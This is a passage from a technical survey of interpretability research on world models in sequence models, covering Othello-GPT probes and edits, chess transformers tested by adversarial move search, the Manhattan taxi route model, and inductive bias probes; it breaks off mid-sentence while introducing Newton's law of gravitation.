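In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Four discs start in the middle, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between C5 and E5 and turns black. If White replies C6, the same disc is trapped diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns white again. The transcript lists only the moves, "C5, C6", and doesn't record that the disc on D5 changed colour twice.

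Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 squares a player can fill, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second Othello-GPT, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

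To test for memorised games, the researchers trained another copy of the model without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games that do open with C5 was still only 0.02%. The model therefore wasn't relying on memorised whole games, but it could still have learned a collection of partial rules, because the middle of a game that opens with C5 looks much like the middle of any other.

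### Probing and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The comparison with the untrained network matters because a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own. If the probe had been working out the board from the moves, it should have done nearly as well on the untrained network, whose activations also carry information about the moves.

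To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers chose one disc and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified it as the other colour. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because information from the earlier layers could otherwise restore the original disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

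On 1,000 ordinary positions, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it made an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The unreachable boards are the more convincing test, because the network could not have memorised their legal moves from training games.

### Why "mine or yours" worked

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the choice of labels. The failure had suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form, but a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when each square was labelled "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" or "empty". With black and white as labels, linear probes stayed at about 75%.

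Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = t · m.

If the network stores m along some direction, a black disc has the value +1 before one move and −1 before the next. A linear probe for colour gives that direction a fixed weight, so any weight will be wrong half the time. A small nonlinear probe can combine t and m to recover the colour, and Nanda speculates in an earlier blog post, *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world*, that the original probe had learned to do this. The network's coding also lets it use one set of rules to predict both players' moves, because swapping all the colours turns Black's legal moves into White's.

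The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as gradient descent.

The result also holds in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports results similar to the original from a network with four layers and one attention head per layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

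Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested whether a network's representation of the board depends on the tokens. They trained one network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, but a rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. When they fed the network ordinary games and applied a single rotation to its activations at any layer but the last, it predicted the right moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly. When the mixture contained games with different rules, such as one that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, a probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as the matching probe. The network apparently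 represents the board itself, in much the same form whatever the tokens or the rules for flipping.

### Many local rules

The edits don't show how the network works out the board. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't work through a long game at one move per layer. In 2024, researchers who had examined individual neurons proposed that it combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the rules from that work. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player.

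Suppose Black has just played A4. The rule marks all three squares as black, which is sometimes right:

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | B4, C4, D4 after the move | The rule is |
|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | black, black, black | right |
| white, black, white | black, black, white | wrong about D4 |
| black, white, white | black, white, white | wrong about C4 and D4 |

In the last case, A4 traps no discs along this line and is legal only because it traps some along another. When the rule gives the wrong result, the network reaches the right colours only in later layers, where other rules outweigh it. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a collection of such heuristics, but they said they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

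Later evidence supports part of this account. Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron's activation, with each tree making at most four checks on the board and the latest move. The trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. Replacing neurons like these with their trees hardly affected the network's accuracy, while removing them greatly reduced it.

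The researchers also switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal, such as a particular diagonal. Outside the middle of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, and in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. Large drops were therefore more common when the neurons matched the pattern, but in most of those positions the probability did not fall that far, so other mechanisms must contribute.

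The heuristics account did less well in a test of how the network flips discs. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes an attempt to match neurons to rules of the form "flip this many discs in this direction". When only a layer's matching neurons were left working, the network updated its record of flipped discs no better than when all the layer's neurons were disabled, except in later layers where many neurons counted as matching. The post calls this mild evidence against the heuristics account. It also reports that attention copies each square's colour from earlier moves, giving extra weight to moves that flipped it. This mechanism is much less local than the A4 rule, though it only approximates what the attention layers do.

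The neurons that fit short rules best are in the sixth and seventh layers, which choose legal moves from the board, while the failed test concerned how earlier layers compute the board. A complete list of local rules would be an exact algorithm for choosing legal moves, like the rules for clock addition. A move is legal if it traps at least one disc in some direction, and there are 960 patterns to check, one for each possible combination of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. The evidence that the model relies on a mere patchwork of rules is therefore stronger for how it computes the board, where a rule like the one for A4 is often wrong.

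### Chess models trained on human games

Early attempts to edit the board state inside the Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that this network had seen too few games, and trained transformers to predict the next character in 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% on an untrained network.

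Karvonen found the piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit also made some of the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

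The model also represented the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished games between weak players from games between strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. The model played badly when a game began with 20 random moves, perhaps because such openings resemble weak play. In these games, adding a vector for high skill raised its win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%.

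### Soundness

A model that makes legal moves 99.8% of the time may still fail in positions that rarely occur in the test games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, test for a stricter property, soundness. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence s, and m(s) the move the model chooses. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s that leaves at least one legal move.

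A single illegal choice proves that a model is unsound, but a model can be sound without having learned the domain. For the walker on the line, a model that always predicts "stay" is sound, because staying is legal at every position.

Nobody can check every chess game, so Balogh and Jelasity search for failures with an attacker that plays White. At each turn, the attacker considers every legal move a and looks at the model's probabilities for the replies. It then plays the move after which some illegal reply b has the highest probability M:

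a* = argmax over legal a of [max over illegal b of M(b | s, a)].

The model plays its most probable move, and the attack succeeds if that move is illegal or if the model wrongly predicts that the game is over. In the standard test, play starts from 1,000 different ten-move openings taken from the training games. Weaker attackers play at random, play the legal moves to which the model gives the highest probability, or try to maximise the errors of a board probe.

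The researchers trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six datasets and four training objectives. Three of the datasets contain random games, and the other three contain games between people or chess programs. The objectives were ordinary next-token prediction, predicting the whole set of legal continuations, and each of these combined with training a linear board probe. None of the 24 models was sound. For ordinary next-token models, the percentages of successful attacks were:

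| How White chooses moves | 500,000 random games | 2 million random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of an illegal reply | 99.6 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 38–39 | 86.4 |
| At random | 95.4 | 85.4 | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| The model's own favourite | 41.9 | 40.8 | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| Largest errors in the board probe | 88.6 | 77.9 | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |

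The model trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time on new games, yet the strongest attack succeeded against it 97.2% of the time. In about half of these successes, the model ended the game while legal moves remained. This also breaks the rules, but it is weaker evidence that the model failed to track the pieces. Game length also contributed to the failures, because many of the models became very unreliable after 150 moves, the maximum length of the training games.

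Attacks succeeded less often against models trained on more data, and much less often against the model trained on human games. After 60 random legal moves, however, the strongest attack on that model succeeded more than twice as often (last column). Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on purposeful play gives high probability to only a few moves, and so tends to stay in familiar kinds of game. The model's training games came from Karvonen's collection, so a high rate of legal moves and an accurate board probe are compatible with failure in unusual positions.

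The choice of attack also matters. Always playing the least probable legal move, a method from earlier work on whole sequences, was about as effective as playing at random.

### Does the decoded board determine the move?

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their models the board a probe decodes has no causal role in predicting the next token. They give several reasons. Attacking the probe was less effective at producing illegal moves than playing at random, and the illegal moves it did produce were usually illegal on the decoded board too. For the model trained on 10 million random games, only 14.4% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, so the probe's mistakes could explain only those. Training that model together with a probe made the decoded board almost perfect, but the strongest attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time.

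This seems to contradict Karvonen, whose edits to the model's internal board changed its moves. The most likely explanation is that the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, while Karvonen edited mostly the middle layers. Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in the smaller, eight-layer model. After edits to the fifth layer, 85.5% of the model's moves were legal on the edited board. After edits to the last layer, 42.5% were legal, barely more than the 41.0% with no edit. By the last layer, the network has presumably turned the board into a move, so any remaining record of the board has little effect. Balogh and Jelasity therefore have good evidence against a causal role for the board at the last layer, but not in the network as a whole.

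A model can represent the board almost perfectly and still choose illegal moves. Some of the most common mistakes were moving a piece that could not legally move, for instance because the move left its king in check, or making a move such as jumping over another piece. A model can make these mistakes by misapplying the rules to a correct board. Only an attempt to move an opponent's piece, or a piece from an empty square, clearly indicates that the model has the board wrong.

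*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) comes close to separating the two problems. The researchers gave a transformer the position itself instead of the list of moves, so it did not have to work out where the pieces were. It always moved legally in familiar positions. On boards with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, it moved legally 97.2% of the time, although all such boards had been removed from the training data. With up to 15 white knights on the board, the rate was 90.2%. The network had learned a good deal about how pieces move in general, but it still made mistakes when given the exact position. These rates are not comparable with those in the attacks, because the researchers chose positions that were unfamiliar, without searching for ones that caused mistakes, and tested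 only one move in each.

### What probes and interventions leave open

In these games, if a probe accurately reads the board from a trained network but the same kind of probe fails on an untrained one, then training produced a readable record of the board. A successful edit to that record is evidence that the network's later layers depend on it.

The network may not rely entirely on its internal board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of an Othello game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. It may be using a simpler method when few squares remain empty. Editing the internal board in these late positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network probably uses more than one method to find legal moves.

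Both methods test only the positions that researchers choose, so neither shows that a network will be right on every legal sequence. An accurate board also doesn't show whether the network computed it with an exact algorithm or with rules that usually work. Whether the network will use the board after fine-tuning on a new Othello task requires a separate test.

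## Consistency over whole sequences: the Manhattan taxi model

In the chess experiments, a single illegal move showed that a model was unsound, but not whether it was still tracking the state of the game. One way to find out is to compare whole continuations, because two sequences of moves that lead to the same state have exactly the same legal continuations. One group of researchers built two measures from this idea and applied them to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They concluded that the models' representation of the streets was incoherent. Two years later, another group examined the activations of one of these models and found an accurate map.

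### Histories that allow the same continuations

The walker on the line is a deterministic finite automaton. It has finitely many states, and the current state and the next token determine the next state. A sequence is valid if it takes the automaton from its starting state to an accepting state. Here the accepting states are the five positions on the line. A sixth state represents having stepped off the line, and no move leads out of it.

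The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows that the valid continuations alone determine the states. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x, s₁x is valid exactly when s₂x is. The smallest automaton for the domain has one state for each group of equivalent histories. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with parity, which needs only two states, "even" and "odd", however long the strings are.

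On the line, "right" leads to position 2 and "right, right" leads to position 3. Both positions allow the same three next moves, so a test of only the next move cannot distinguish them. Two-move sequences reveal the difference, because "left, left" is legal from position 3 but not from position 2.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model that allows exactly the valid next tokens after every valid history also allows exactly the valid continuations. But a model that is nearly always right about the next token may still be far from recovering the states. Their example is cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone lines up four. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full.

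Suppose a predictor gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. In all of these states, every move it predicts is legal, although it keeps no record of the board. We could expose this by comparing a column of 400 discs with one of 401, but we would have to add 600 discs to see a difference, because both have room for 599 more and only the first has room for a 600th.

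### Compression and distinction

To apply this idea to a trained network, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

For the compression metric, they choose a state and two different histories of equal length that lead to it. They sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first history and check whether it also accepts them after the second. A single disagreement gives the pair a score of zero. The four-move lookup table would fail on the histories "right, left" and "stay, stay", because it stops treating them alike after three more stays.

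The distinction metric uses two histories that lead to different states. The boundary between the states consists of the continuations that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at their last move. "Left, left" and "stay, left, left" are both on the boundary between positions 3 and 2. Let B be the true boundary and Bₘ the boundary implied by the model. Let D be the set of all continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, and Dₘ the set that the model accepts after the first history but not the second. Then

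recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B|, and precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|.

Recall is low if the model misses real differences between states, and precision is low if its outputs imply differences that don't exist. The full sets are too large to list, so the researchers estimate both scores from samples and short continuations.

The blind Connect-4 predictor treats all histories alike, so its recall is zero but its compression score is perfect. A compression score therefore means little unless the model also distinguishes states and does its task reasonably well.

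### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence contains the starting intersection, the destination, the directions in order and an end marker, but not the intersections along the way. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states.

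They generated the routes in three ways:

- Shortest paths connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 (2.9 million routes).
- Noisy shortest paths do the same after random delays are added to the streets, in 50 versions (31 million routes).
- Random walks take random legal turns for up to 100 moves (91 million routes).

The transformer trained on shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and those trained on the other two datasets had 1.5 billion each. Given new start and destination pairs from the test data, they produced valid routes 96–99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

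| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model could tell different states apart, but half the time it gave inconsistent predictions for two routes that led to the same state. When the researchers compared only the next token, its compression score was 100%, so the inconsistencies appeared further along the route. The scores also depend on the threshold ε. When ε was one in a million, the model's compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11. No threshold they tried gave high scores on all three measures.

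The Othello-GPT trained on random games did much better on the same measures, scoring 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction, but the version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. Eight large language models, all now well out of date, also scored poorly when tested on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, because it often judged the same new statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set.

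### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by a model's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm keeps every intersection in its real place and uses real streets wherever it can. When a route includes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds the false street that lets it follow the rest of the route for longest. For the random-walk model, the map contained streets that led east but were labelled north-west, and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets.

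As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed a random direction in some of them, so that the share of faulty routes matched the model's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. This rules out isolated random errors as the explanation, but the model could still represent the streets correctly and sometimes misrepresent the current position, since the resulting errors wouldn't be random either.

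They also replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination within 100 moves. In a harsher version, they used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The percentages of valid routes were:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
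| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks, lowest-ranked turns | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

Detours most disrupted the models with low compression and distinction scores. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City" and that this incoherence made them fragile on tasks close to the one they had learned.

### An accurate map in the random-walk model

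Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. To decode the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

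To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. In each test, the taxi stood at an intersection X, one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T, another intersection one move from the same destination but on a different side. The edit succeeded if the model chose the move that leads from T to the destination. This happened in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 8.0% with random intersections and none without an edit. In a larger test, the edit succeeded more than half the time for 94.0% of the intersections they could test.

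The model also encodes how the streets connect. For each of the eight directions, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict from the current activations which intersection a move would reach. At intersections left out of their training, the probes predicted the correct destination for 89.2% of legal moves, including moves the taxi never made. When the researchers passed an intersection's average activations directly to the model's output layer, the output matched the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.

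The model keeps a running record of its position instead of recalculating it from the whole route. When the researchers removed position information from all the earlier moves of a ride, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept that information for the last six moves, accuracy was 91.7%.

A separate representation, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, encodes the direction to the destination as an angle in a two-dimensional plane. Probing recovered this direction with a median error of 18.1°. Setting the angle to a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way. When the researchers removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane had no effect. So the model uses largely separate mechanisms to choose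 legal turns and to head for its destination.

### Overlapping representations

If the map is accurate, something else must cause the illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to superposition, in which a network stores many features along overlapping directions. The model has 4,516 directions that represent intersections, and 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among them. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48.1°, so activity along one also registers on the other.

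For example, suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 430, which is about normal. The signal for a neighbour at 48.1° is then about 287, a gap of 143. If the true intersection's signal falls to 244, the gap shrinks to 81, and noise from other directions can more easily make the wrong intersection's signal stronger.

Many such mistakes do no harm, because the model tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions, as some other sequence models do with states. If the model confuses two of these intersections, its next turn is still legal, and it can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. This grouping seems to form early in training. After 3,000 training steps in a smaller model, the decoded sets of legal moves were 98% correct, but only 22% of intersections could be reliably decoded.

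The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states are rare in training, where a typical route starts 9 moves from its destination, compared with 32 in the map reconstruction. They made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the reconstruction test, but 57.4% of the rides with an illegal turn went wrong in such a state.

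In 25% of the illegal turns, the strongest direction belonged to a wrong intersection that overlapped with the true one. In 29%, it belonged to an intersection with almost no overlap, which means the position signal had largely broken down. In another 24%, the true intersection's direction was still the strongest, but others contributed enough to favour an illegal turn. A further 16% occurred when a signal to give up and stop was also active. Removing the noise cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the group. Weakening the signal and adding noise in healthy states produced new illegal turns.

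Detours cause the same problem. A single forced turn barely affected the position signal, but repeated forced turns left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride.

### Why pairs fail the compression test

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, 94 of which failed. In all 146, both histories decoded to the right intersection. The failures therefore didn't start with a mistake about where the two routes met.

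They then kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination:

| Moves to the destination | 1–4 | 12–20 | 31–45 | 46–60 | 61–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Illegal moves per 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1.18 | 4.45 | 9.18 |

The number of errors per move rose about 150-fold as continuations got longer. If the map just had wrong streets scattered through it, longer continuations would contain more errors in total, but the number per move should stay roughly constant.

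The most direct test was to add the correct intersection's direction to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns. The gains were smaller on the other two measures. Success under the harsher detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, removing only a quarter of the failures, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, closing a third of the shortfall. A weak position signal therefore causes some of the failures but doesn't account for all of them, although the edit acted at a single layer and a better one might do more.

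### Other training data and objectives

The accurate map depends on the random walks. In the shortest-path model, only 12.7% of intersections could be decoded at least 90% of the time, and in the noisy version 17.1%. Both models encoded roughly which way to go, but seemingly not their exact location, which would explain why changing even 1% of their turns did so much damage.

Changing the training objective doesn't make up for narrow data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on shortest paths to predict up to eight tokens ahead. Position probes were 93–97% accurate, but compression rose from 0.11 to at most 0.14.

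With random walks, longer training seemed to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network with as many layers as the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but much narrower ones, for six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes with random detours at 75% of turns. A version also trained to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and 95%. However, Teoh and colleagues used only destinations within 50 moves, so that poor long-range planning wouldn't look like a poor map. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code, the longer-trained ordinary network scored 0.52 on compression, the same as the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most of the apparent gain in compression therefore probably came from the shorter distances. The improvement under detours was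 more robust, with 77.5% success in the harsher test compared with 63.1%.

### What the two studies dispute

The two studies agree on most of the behaviour. The random-walk model nearly always makes legal turns on familiar rides, its activations reveal the current intersection, and it becomes unreliable on long or unusual rides. They also agree that models trained on random walks do much better than those trained on shortest paths. They disagree about whether the failures are evidence of an incoherent map inside the model. The tests measure different things:

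| Test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn | Is the model's first choice legal on familiar rides? | What happens on unusual rides |
| Compression | Does the model accept the same continuations after two histories of one state? | Whether the map or the tracking of position is at fault |
| Distinction | Does the model separate different states by the right continuations? | Whether it treats all histories of one state alike |
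| Map reconstruction | Which single map best fits the routes produced? | Whether the model contains that map |
| Detours | Does the model still arrive after forced turns? | Which part of the computation failed |
| Decoding | Do the activations identify intersections and streets? | Whether the model uses them |
| Editing | Do the encoded position and direction guide its moves? | Whether they stay reliable on every ride |

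Vafa and colleagues define recovery by behaviour, requiring the model to accept all valid continuations of every history and no others. The random-walk model fails by that definition, and the reanalysis does not change this. The compression failures are also real. The strength of the position signal depends partly on how predictable the route was, so two histories that lead to the same state can produce different internal representations, even when the correct intersection can be decoded from both.

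But this model's incoherent routes don't show that its internal map is incoherent. In the representational sense, the model has learned most of Manhattan's structure and uses it. The original conclusion that the map is incoherent fits the two shortest-path models better, because intersections are hard to decode from them and edits to their encoded position seldom work.

Vafa and colleagues hoped that a sequence model could yield a map of an unsurveyed city. The reanalysis by Beckmann and colleagues only partly fulfils that hope, because they needed the real map to label each visit before they could find the intersections in the activations.

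## Using learned structure on a new task: the planetary orbit experiments

The taxi model uses its map of Manhattan to choose turns, which is what its training rewarded. We could also ask whether the map would help it learn something new from a few examples, such as which intersections have a traffic light. If so, the model has learned the domain's structure in the transfer sense. Vafa and colleagues built a general test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and applied it to walks on a line, Othello and planetary orbits.

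### The inductive bias probe

They call the test an inductive bias probe, although it looks only at outputs and never reads activations. For the line and Othello it works like this:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained network on a small set of sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Record the network's outputs on other sequences.
4. Go back to the pretrained network and repeat with new labels.

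The small set leaves some states unlabelled, so often no answer is the correct one. The researchers therefore don't score accuracy. They check whether the outputs depend on the state. Let φ(x) be the state after the sequence x, and m_D(x) the output for x after fine-tuning on the data set D. The two measures, averaged over data sets and pairs of sequences, are

respecting state: R-IB = Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)],
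distinguishing state: D-IB = 1 − Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)].

Suppose we label only two walks: "stay, stay, right", which ends at position 2, and "right, right, stay, stay", which ends at position 3. A network could explain the labels by the position or by the last move. There are four ways to label the two positions (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1), so we fine-tune four times. Here are the outputs on four new walks:

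| New walk | Position | Outputs if the network uses the position | Outputs if it uses the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, right | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The network that uses the position gets 1 for respecting state and 0.5 for distinguishing it, which is the most we can expect because two different positions get the same random label half the time. The network that uses the last move gets 0.5 and 0.25. A network that always outputs 0 would get 1 and 0, so the test needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get.

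### Scores on the line and in Othello

The researchers tested a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory), a transformer, and Mamba and Mamba-2, two newer designs that, like the recurrent networks, carry a running summary along the sequence. They fine-tuned each network in 100 rounds, with 100 examples per round. For comparison, they did the same with networks that started from random weights.

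| Network | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

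Each arrow goes from the score without pretraining to the score with it. Every pretrained network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello.

On the line, pretraining made all five networks better at respecting state, but the transformer scored only 0.48. The other four pass a summary from one move to the next, which may help them track a position. All the networks did well on a line of two positions and got worse as the line grew to five.

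In Othello, pretraining lowered every network's distinguishing score and did not improve the transformer's respecting score. This is odd, since linear probes can recover the board almost perfectly from transformers trained on the game. The random labels may partly explain it, because a network that learned a smooth function of the board would tend to give similar boards the same output, which would lower its distinguishing score. A high distinguishing score can also be misleading. The untrained recurrent network scored 0.99 because its outputs varied so much, even between sequences that led to the same board. When the researchers raised the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's distinguishing score rose from 0.36 to 0.85, but its respecting score fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

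Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three less arbitrary tasks: reporting whether black or white had more discs, whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, and whether black had more along the edges. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first task, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. Pretraining clearly helped with these functions of the board, although the probe's scores for the same network had not improved.

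The paper concludes that networks with better probe scores transfer better, based on correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between the transfer results and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but it omits the signs of these correlations. Recomputing them from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. The untrained recurrent network, with a ratio of about 23, strongly influences these figures, but they don't support the paper's conclusion.

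### States that allow the same moves

If a network's extrapolations don't follow the state, they may follow something coarser. Vafa and colleagues suspected the set of legal next tokens, since next-token training most directly rewards learning that set. Different states can share the same set. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, and in Othello, two quite different boards can have the same legal moves.

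The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network to output the whole Othello board. Its boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. They then calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves, where the transformer scored 0.46, and pairs with different legal moves, where it scored 0.63. On the line, the corresponding scores were 0.63 and 0.71. All five architectures scored higher on pairs with different legal moves in both domains. This resembles the result for the taxi model, which tended to represent intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways.

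So the networks group states by their legal moves, but this accounts for only part of the failure. A transformer that used only the legal moves would score close to 1 on boards whose legal moves differ, but this one scored 0.63.

### From orbits to forces

The planetary experiment takes its idea from the history of astronomy. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His laws predict where a planet will be, but they don't say how hard the sun pulls on it or apply to anything that isn't in orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation does both. The force between two bodies is

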